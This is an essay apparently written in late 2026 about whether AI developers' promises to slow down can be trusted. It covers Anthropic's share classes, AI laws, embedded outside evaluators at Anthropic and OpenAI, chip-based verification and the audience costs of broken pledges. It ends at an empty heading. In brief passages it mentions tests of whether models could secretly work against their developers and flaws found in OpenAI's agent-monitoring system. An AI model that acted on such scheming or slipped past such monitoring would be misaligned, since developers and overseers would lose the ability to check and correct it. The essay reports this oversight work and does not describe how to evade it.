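Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any such listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Its prospectus described five classes of shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

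| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
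| N | Mainly strategic partners | Almost no votes |

Anthropic's share structure moved the power to waive restraint away from outside investors. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, and public investors can't outvote the founders. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Competitors should now ask mainly whether Anthropic's founders and staff, rather than its investors, would tolerate caution.

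Employees with shares helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. Anthropic's arrangement may weaken that pressure, because employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up the most money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity. They still have a great deal at stake, since at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, someone with a 1 per cent holding who gave away 80 per cent of it would keep $3 billion.

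Public investors can also sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock at a discount because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. This warning may help it stay cautious, because shareholders who read it before buying have little basis for claiming they weren't told.

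Anthropic's contracts for computing power may be a stronger pressure against pausing. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reported that the company has around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. If Anthropic stops a training run, it must still pay for the chips. It can use them to serve customers or do safety research, but a long pause without enough of either would be very expensive. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its listing raised more, so it can cover its next few months of spending without investors' goodwill.

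Going public did not immediately prevent restraint. Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had not intended to slow down on its own, so the delay went somewhat further than the company had led investors to expect. But the founders who control the company chose the delay, so it is evidence that the structure allows caution, not evidence of what would happen if they wanted to speed up.

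### The warning that a slow change gives

A reversible restraint may still be useful if reversing it takes time and happens in public. Competitors don't need a guarantee that a developer will hold back forever, as long as they know they will learn of a change in time to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the lead from a secret sprint, (1 − g)L, can be used to estimate how much a disclosure requirement would help. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the speed of racing, and L is how long a firm's progress stays hidden. If safety research advances at half the speed of racing and progress stays hidden for six months, the firm's lead equals three months of work at full speed. If the firm had to disclose its change of course within 30 days, the lead would shrink to half a month. If it had to disclose before it started, and its rival could respond at once, it would gain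 no lead. Real companies need time to respond, so a longer notice period would be better, but even a short one removes most of the advantage of sprinting in secret.

Some parts of Anthropic's governance structure change slowly. If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, so rivals would have almost 18 months' notice. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so new shareholders would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the elected directors. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

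The listing has also made changes in the structure easier to see, because a company listed in the United States generally has four business days to report a director's departure or an amendment to its charter. By contrast, Willison (2026) could trace a change in Anthropic's stated purpose only because someone had obtained the company's certificates from the state of Delaware and shared them. The purpose had changed from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used the same method to find the voting thresholds for changing the Trust's powers. Kingston learned from LinkedIn that Kreps had left.

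All of this warns competitors about a change in who controls Anthropic, but the founders could abandon caution without any change in control. A majority of the seven could quickly and informally decide to support a faster pace, and this would neither start a notice period nor give the company a governance change to report. Eighteen months' notice of a change in share classes is of little use to a competitor worried about next month's training run.

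### Law as a commitment the company can't waive

A developer's board can't repeal a statute, so a law that forbids racing is the most natural remedy for the commitment problem. Most current rules for frontier developers instead require them to disclose how they manage risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own framework and may rewrite it. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, and by allowing the European Commission to restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

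Amodei proposed stricter federal rules in November 2026. According to UA.News, a regulator would set capability levels above which companies would need adequate safeguards to train or deploy a model, and could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The table applies the four questions to the California and EU laws and to this proposal.

| | California | European Union | Amodei's proposal |
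|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers restraint | Whatever the company's own framework specifies | A systemic risk that the company or the Commission identifies | A capability level set by a regulator |
| Who can waive it | The company, by rewriting its framework | The Commission, by not enforcing the duty, or EU legislators | The regulator or Congress |
| Cost to a company that ignores it | Up to $1 million per violation | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or loss of the European market | Possibly a ban on release |
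| What a rival can see | The new framework and the reasons for it, within 30 days | Formal action by the Commission, but probably not earlier private discussions | Changes to the published levels |

California law holds a company to a safety promise only while the promise remains in the company's framework. To relax a safeguard, the company can change the text and publish it with a justification. The law therefore adds credibility mainly by requiring this public notice, which covers only what the company chose to put in its framework. If the framework doesn't mention the pace of training, the company can double that pace without telling anyone.

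The penalty would not deter a company determined to race either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. The EU's percentage fine is much harder to ignore because it grows with the company, but the relevant duties apply to models offered in Europe. A company could use a new model internally to speed up its research without offering it to anyone.

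Amodei's proposal would close that gap by making it illegal to end the wait early. A company could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later models for about the first 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could lengthen the period. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of what it wants the law to require. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company thinks it can accept if its rivals have to match it.

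### What support for a binding law reveals

A company's support for such a law suggests that it prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but not that it would slow down alone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a binding rule even if it meant to race without one, so competitors can't take its support as proof of sincerity.

Endorsing a bill also costs very little if the bill is unlikely to pass. Suppose a company wants to race, and a law would cost it 60 in the units of the earlier examples. If its endorsement raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the endorsement has an expected cost of 0.6, which a pretender would accept to look responsible. Spending years and a lot of money to get the bill passed would be more convincing, because the company would be making it more likely that it is constrained in the future.

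David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes an industry's rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the rules for AI are being debated openly in front of a wary public. Both points are reasonable, and a rival can't settle the matter by guessing at Amodei's motives, but it can check whether the details of the law would hurt Anthropic.

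In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that federal rules should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from liability for damage. A company that wanted only to shield itself would ask for the opposite on both points. But in October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's leading lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, including its treatment of whether federal rules would override state laws. Competitors could reasonably give more weight to the text Anthropic's lobbyists eventually support than to Amodei's essay.

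OpenAI's proposal is harder to assess in this way. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving they can control each level before moving to the next. They didn't say what role government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without an enforcer, each developer would decide for itself whether it had met the standard.

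## Verification by outsiders

A competitor that wants to know whether a pause is real has to confirm that no secret training run is under way. An inspector who finds one has settled the question, but finding none doesn't prove that the pause is real, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. Photographs of empty fields likewise can't prove that a country has no missiles.

The developer's claim also has to be precise enough to check. Anthropic's pretraining delay allows smaller research projects to continue, so an inspector who found thousands of chips in use could not conclude from that alone that the company had broken its commitment. The inspector would first need to know how large a research run can be before it counts as pretraining.

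### The traces a training run leaves

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to hide from everyone. But the people who can see evidence of the run are rarely the competitors who need to be convinced.

| Trace | Who could see it | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and cooling at a data centre | The site's operator, the power company and, roughly, anyone with satellite images | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
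| Records of which jobs run on which chips | The developer's infrastructure staff, and perhaps its cloud supplier | What a job labelled as research is really for |
| Staff assignments | Colleagues, and competitors who hear about moves | Whether a team is preparing a run or carrying one out |
| Saved copies of models, training logs, code and staff messages | Employees, and outsiders with similar access | Little, if the records are complete |

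Electricity use would not reliably show whether Anthropic had paused, because the company would presumably use the spare chips to serve customers. A cloud supplier can see more, and Google supplies Anthropic with computing power while competing with it. But a supplier that studied a customer's private records to learn its plans would soon struggle to attract business.

The most informative evidence is inside the company. For example, only a record of what staff asked the model to do would show whether they had kept to a limit on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

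### How much a clean report should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer's pause is real. Inspectors visit, and they would find any hidden training run with probability d and never mistake an honest pause for one.

Out of 100 developers like this one, 30 would be pausing honestly and 70 would be hiding a run. If d is 0.8, the inspectors would catch 56 of the 70 and miss 14. They would issue 44 clean reports, 30 of them accurate, so a clean report should raise the rival's belief to 68 per cent. If d is only 0.3, they would miss 49, and a clean report should raise the rival's belief to just 38 per cent. In general,

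belief after a clean report = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d)).

In the earlier two-company illustration, the rival held back once its belief passed a threshold of 1/2. A clean report can raise its belief to that threshold only if d is at least 0.57. A rival that expected to lose less from a disaster would need better inspectors. With a loss of 350 instead of 400, the threshold rises to about 0.71, and d must be at least 0.83.

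Several weak inspections can together give stronger evidence than one. If three inspectors each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden run, three clean reports would raise the rival's belief that there is no such run to about 56 per cent, provided the inspectors' chances of missing it are independent. If the developer shows all three the same rooms and files, the second and third reports add almost nothing.

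d depends on whether inspectors are allowed to see the relevant evidence, whether they recognise what they find, and whether they can tell anyone. If each of these has a probability of 0.9, d is about 0.73, and a clean report raises the rival's belief to 61 per cent. If the developer could suppress half of all unwelcome findings, the third probability would fall to 0.5 and d to about 0.41, and a clean report would raise the rival's belief to only 42 per cent. The inspectors would have the same skill and access, but the rival couldn't tell whether they had found nothing or had been silenced by the developer. The right to publish therefore became the main dispute when AI companies began inviting evaluators inside.

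### From a promise to a contract

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The arrangement grew out of shorter visits, many of them by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

The companies had considerable control over those visits. In the project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw at any point and could remove or anonymise private information about itself. Companies saw a draft a week before publication as advance notice, but publication did not require their approval.

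OpenAI had more control in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

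On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

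Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

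Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the removals were major, which is more than METR and Redwood were allowed in the summer.

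Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reported that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

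METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started at that level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute. A competitor who reads that outsiders have examined Anthropic should therefore check which level of access those outsiders had.

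### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

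| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only what each agreed project needs, and no access to the internal messaging system |
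| Publication | No veto; METR may dispute redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information; Apollo may explain how that affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms give OpenAI less power than a veto would, but they make a conversation with a worried engineer hard to use as evidence.

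Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and the employees they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics have made similar complaints. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak knows the subject well, having been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, but he isn't a neutral witness because OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers.

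OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's argument that seeing source code, training data and unreleased models will help assessors find failures the company had not anticipated.

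That may well be true, and the projects could make OpenAI's models safer. But they are much less useful to a competitor that wants to know whether OpenAI has slowed down. METR will examine one training run that OpenAI has already told it about, and this wouldn't reveal a second run elsewhere. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI is keeping to its own safety practices and commitments. In the earlier calculation, d could be high for a flaw in an alignment test and close to zero for a hidden run.

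### What METR has published from inside

METR has published a good deal about both companies, but as of 23 November it had listed nothing that it described as the work of the six-person team at Anthropic. METR's most informative recent report, on 5 November, came from a separate investigation that began before the team was in place.

For that investigation, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed around 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

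These findings were awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had called for a slower pace during the investigation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

METR's evidence included three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. A rival that judged Anthropic's pace by its public releases would therefore have underestimated it.

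But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing, so readers had to take METR's word that the evidence supported its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

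### Whether to take an evaluator's word

METR's record is part of the reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that rated the danger from automated research as very low, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. An evaluator that has criticised a company before is more believable when it later finds nothing wrong, because there is some reason to think it would have reported a problem.

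METR also depends on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. It recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A developer therefore has little financial power over METR, but it can still decide whether to give METR access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in future had influenced what they wrote and what they left out.

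A rival can tolerate some doubt about whether inspectors would report a hidden training run. If the inspectors would find such a run with a probability of 0.8, a clean report still makes the rival confident enough to stop racing, as long as it thinks the chance that they would keep quiet is below about 29 per cent. A more suspicious rival would go on racing, however much access the inspectors had.

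The team's size is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation gives this worry some support. The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

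John Strand of Black Hills Information Security disagreed with Krell, calling Anthropic's decision the best news he had seen all week. Krell, too, preferred having the team to having none. How much the shortage of people matters depends on what they have to verify. They would have to understand an enormous amount of research to judge whether a company's models are safe. But confirming that no large pretraining run has started would mainly require complete records of how the company uses its chips, which six people could probably check.

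The information that Anthropic excludes from METR's access may matter less than it seems, because an evaluator can tell that a training run is taking place without seeing customer data or the model's design. But Anthropic also regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the permitted redactions cover this information, METR might be able to announce that the company had kept to its delay but not show how it knew.

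Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison flatters the company, since banks get larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Examiners also work for an authority that the bank didn't choose and can't send away. American regulators keep most of what their examiners learn confidential, so banks don't read each other's inspection reports and instead rely on the regulator to act if something is wrong. METR can't order Anthropic to stop anything. Publishing its findings is almost its only power, so redactions weaken it far more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

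### Proving restraint without giving away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a general form of this conflict in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms control agreement requires enough inspection to show that each side is complying. But an inspector who can confirm that a country isn't building weapons may also learn where its forces are and how to attack them. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can detect cheating without making the inspected country too vulnerable, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

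An AI company fears a competitor copying its methods more than it fears an attack. In the two-company illustration, a developer gains 60 from mutual restraint, so it would accept an inspection that persuaded its rival if the leaked secrets were worth no more than 60 to it. If inspectors could reach the necessary detection rate of 0.57 only by leaking secrets worth 70, even a completely sincere developer would do better to refuse. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a developer is hiding something.

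One way to avoid the conflict is to use a third party that sees everything and publishes little, but the company has to trust it to keep secrets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access publicly available models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers is an obvious target, so the companies' fear of leaks is understandable.

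Researchers have also looked for technical methods that could confirm a pause while revealing almost nothing else. The best-known proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) that they were working on. The developer would keep records showing how each declared training run produced its weights. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the declared runs. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

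Inspectors could detect a hidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose the run uses 5 per cent of a company's chips, and each of those chips holds a fingerprint that matches no declared run. A random sample of 60 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the company has ten thousand chips or a million. If the run uses only 1 per cent of the chips, the chance falls to 45 per cent. This assumes that the company can't tamper with the fingerprints or keep chips off the list that inspectors sample from.

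*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, identified six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. These included security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. At the time, some of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

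Lawmakers have concentrated on the easier task of verifying where chips are. Amodei supports a bill on chip security in his second essay, according to thezvi. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. That could help prevent smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

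Even perfect monitoring of computing power would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Most of the acceleration came from AI helping with research. Counting chips can therefore help verify a promise not to begin a large training run, but not a promise to make progress more slowly.

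### What a rival learns that the public doesn't need to know

The public mainly wants to know whether a company's AI is dangerous and whether the company is honest about it. METR's November report helped answer those questions, even with its redactions. A rival deciding whether to slow down wants to know what its competitor is doing now and whether it would soon find out about any change.

METR's report was slow by this standard. Anthropic finished training one of the three unreleased models in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October. Competitors who relied on METR learned about all three on 5 November, more than three months after the first was finished. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, a sprint that stays hidden for three months gains the equivalent of six weeks at full speed. A single report doesn't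 guarantee that a later sprint would be revealed even that soon, because nobody knows when the next report will come.

Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from its competitors. Unlike the public, though, competitors can compare METR's conclusions with their own private data. An engineer at OpenAI who knows how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research can judge whether the figure for Anthropic is plausible. A developer can also publish some of its own data. OpenAI has released figures on how well successive models predict text, which thezvi called an excellent sign. But figures that a company selects and reports itself don't solve the information problem.

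A single evaluator with deep access to both companies might be more useful to them, because it could tell each one whether the other was keeping to a comparable pace without revealing any methods. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI has given it a much narrower task. The companies have also proposed that embedded evaluators not work at two developers at once. This would make a direct comparison harder, although separate teams could still report to a common office.

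Anthropic's delay until January would be a good first test, because the claim is fairly narrow and METR's team is already on site. A competitor would want METR to state, while the delay is still in force, that it has seen the complete records of how Anthropic uses its chips and found no run of the kind the company has postponed. Anthropic couldn't veto such a statement under the October terms, but the terms, as reported, don't require METR to make one.

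## Public pledges and the cost of breaking them

Anthropic has said publicly that it will not start its next pretraining run before January. No contract or law requires it to wait, but if it began early and the news came out, some employees might resign and some officials might stop trusting its other promises. Political scientists call this kind of loss an audience cost, and it makes a public pledge a tied-hands signal. A competitor deciding how far to rely on the pledge has to judge how large the loss would be.

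### When the penalty outweighs the temptation

The idea comes from research on international crises. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader with no intention of fighting would therefore be reluctant to keep escalating, so each side can learn how willing the other is to fight.

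Fearon distinguishes the audience cost from the loss of whatever was in dispute. A leader who gives up a province loses it regardless of what anyone said beforehand. Likewise, people who think racing is reckless would be angry with any developer that raced. The audience cost is only the extra anger at a developer that had promised not to race.

Applied to AI, a pledge of restraint is believable as long as

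gain from breaking it < chance of discovery × penalty.

In the earlier two-company example, a developer that gave no weight to disaster would gain 30 by racing against a restrained rival. Any penalty above 30 would deter it from breaking its pledge if discovery were certain, but the penalty would have to exceed 60 if the chance of discovery were one half.

The gain from breaking a pledge can also grow after the developer makes it. Suppose a breach is certain to be discovered and the penalty is 40. If AI becomes better at building its successors, a head start is worth more. Once the gain from racing exceeds 40, the pledge no longer restrains the developer. A competitor therefore has to compare the penalty with what the developer will stand to gain later.

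### Experiments on broken promises

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that the public imposes such penalties. Americans in its survey experiments read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said that the United States would stay out, and in another he threatened to send troops. The United States stayed out in both cases, so any difference in approval was due to the empty threat. The threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

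A developer that pledges restraint is promising not to do something, the opposite of a threat. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of commitment on 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014. They also told some participants that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president said and did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
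|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | |
| Threatened force and did nothing | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% | |
| Promised to stay out and used force | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, compared with using force after a threat, and lost 22 for making an empty threat. When the president cited new information, the 12-point penalty shrank to 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

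A developer that promised not to train a model and then trained it would be in the same position as the president who promised to stay out. This is discouraging, because a developer can nearly always cite something new as a reason, such as a rival's release or better safety tests.

Levy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one reason for the smaller penalty. The president's threat named the event that would trigger it, whereas people may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If they are right, breaking a pledge with a clear trigger and an end date would bring a larger penalty than breaking a general promise of caution. Either way, these are the opinions of people with nothing at stake, and a 12-point fall in approval can't be converted into an estimate of lost staff or sales.

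A rival must also expect the penalty, or it has no reason to believe the pledge. In October 2025, for *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who threatened to remove an American military base by force and then did nothing. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if the leader had made no threat. The threat also made them more likely to expect an attack.

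Participants expected about the same penalty whether the foreign country was a democracy or a dictatorship. If competitors judge the same way, they may find a pledge as credible from a developer with indifferent employees as from one whose staff would revolt if it were broken. But company leaders may judge differently from the public. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament and found that tied-hands signals affected their assessments of resolve. How much they believed the signals depended on their existing views about foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

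### What leaders do when they can choose their words

Real crises give the theory less support. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs made a difference. Leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back down. Voters care more about how a policy turns out than about whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

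A leader who has made a threat can usually find a way out of it. Snyder and Borghard list several from earlier research. The leader can argue that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that a concession elsewhere has removed the need to act, that a token gesture has already fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. An AI company could adapt all of these arguments. It might describe a large training run as a research project, or say that new safety work has made the rest of a pause unnecessary.

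Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see the heaviest penalties. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made this argument before Snyder and Borghard published their study. Snyder and Borghard tried to address the problem by examining what leaders considered before acting, but such records are incomplete.

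The experiments show that people dislike inconsistency when a researcher shows it to them. The historical evidence suggests that this dislike matters little compared with what people stand to gain or lose from the outcome. An AI company's audiences have a lot to gain or lose, so the historical evidence is probably the better guide to how they would behave.

### Who could punish a developer, and for what

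| Audience | What it can observe | What it can do | When it might punish restraint instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Training runs and internal plans | Resign, object or leak | When a pause threatens their shares or the company's survival |
| Recruits | The company's public record, and gossip | Work elsewhere | When they want to build the most capable models |
| Customers | Products and prices | Switch to a competitor | When a competitor has a better model |
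| Investors | Company filings and the press | Sell shares or refuse new funding | When delay reduces expected profit |
| Officials | What companies report, and what the law lets officials demand | Investigate, regulate or cancel contracts | When they want the technology for defence or economic growth |

Employees are the only audience likely to notice a breach as it happens, and they are hard to replace. A company that recruited people by promising caution should therefore face a higher penalty for abandoning it than one that did not. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power against a cautious board. Employees who worry about AI may also stay after a broken pledge because they think they can do more good inside the company.

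Customers have the least reason to object to a broken pledge. If a developer releases a better model two months earlier than it promised, its customers get to use it sooner. They resemble the voters in Snyder and Borghard's cases, who judged leaders mainly by results. Customers might object if the developer had skipped safeguards they relied on, such as protection against leaks of their data.

Officials can punish a company for restraint. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon asked two major defence contractors how much they relied on Claude, according to thezvi's *AI #157*. Officials were then threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The dispute was about how the government could use AI, not how fast Anthropic developed it, but it showed that keeping a restriction can be more dangerous for a company than dropping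 one.

### What courts could add

A company that misleads people can also face legal claims. American investors can sue over false statements that affected a share price, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. State laws give similar protection. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court let the case proceed, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, a tiny amount for a company its size.

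These laws mainly cover lies about the present. A developer that announced a pause while secretly continuing to train would be making a false statement of fact, but one that sincerely planned to pause until January and changed its mind in December probably would not be, provided it didn't hide the change. Courts also tend to dismiss general claims, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The law therefore helps more with the information problem than with the commitment problem.

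To sue, shareholders also need to have lost money. If investors learned that a company had broken its pause and was now ahead of its competitors, the share price might rise, and shareholders would have no loss to sue over. They would have a stronger case if the breach led to an accident or a government investigation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

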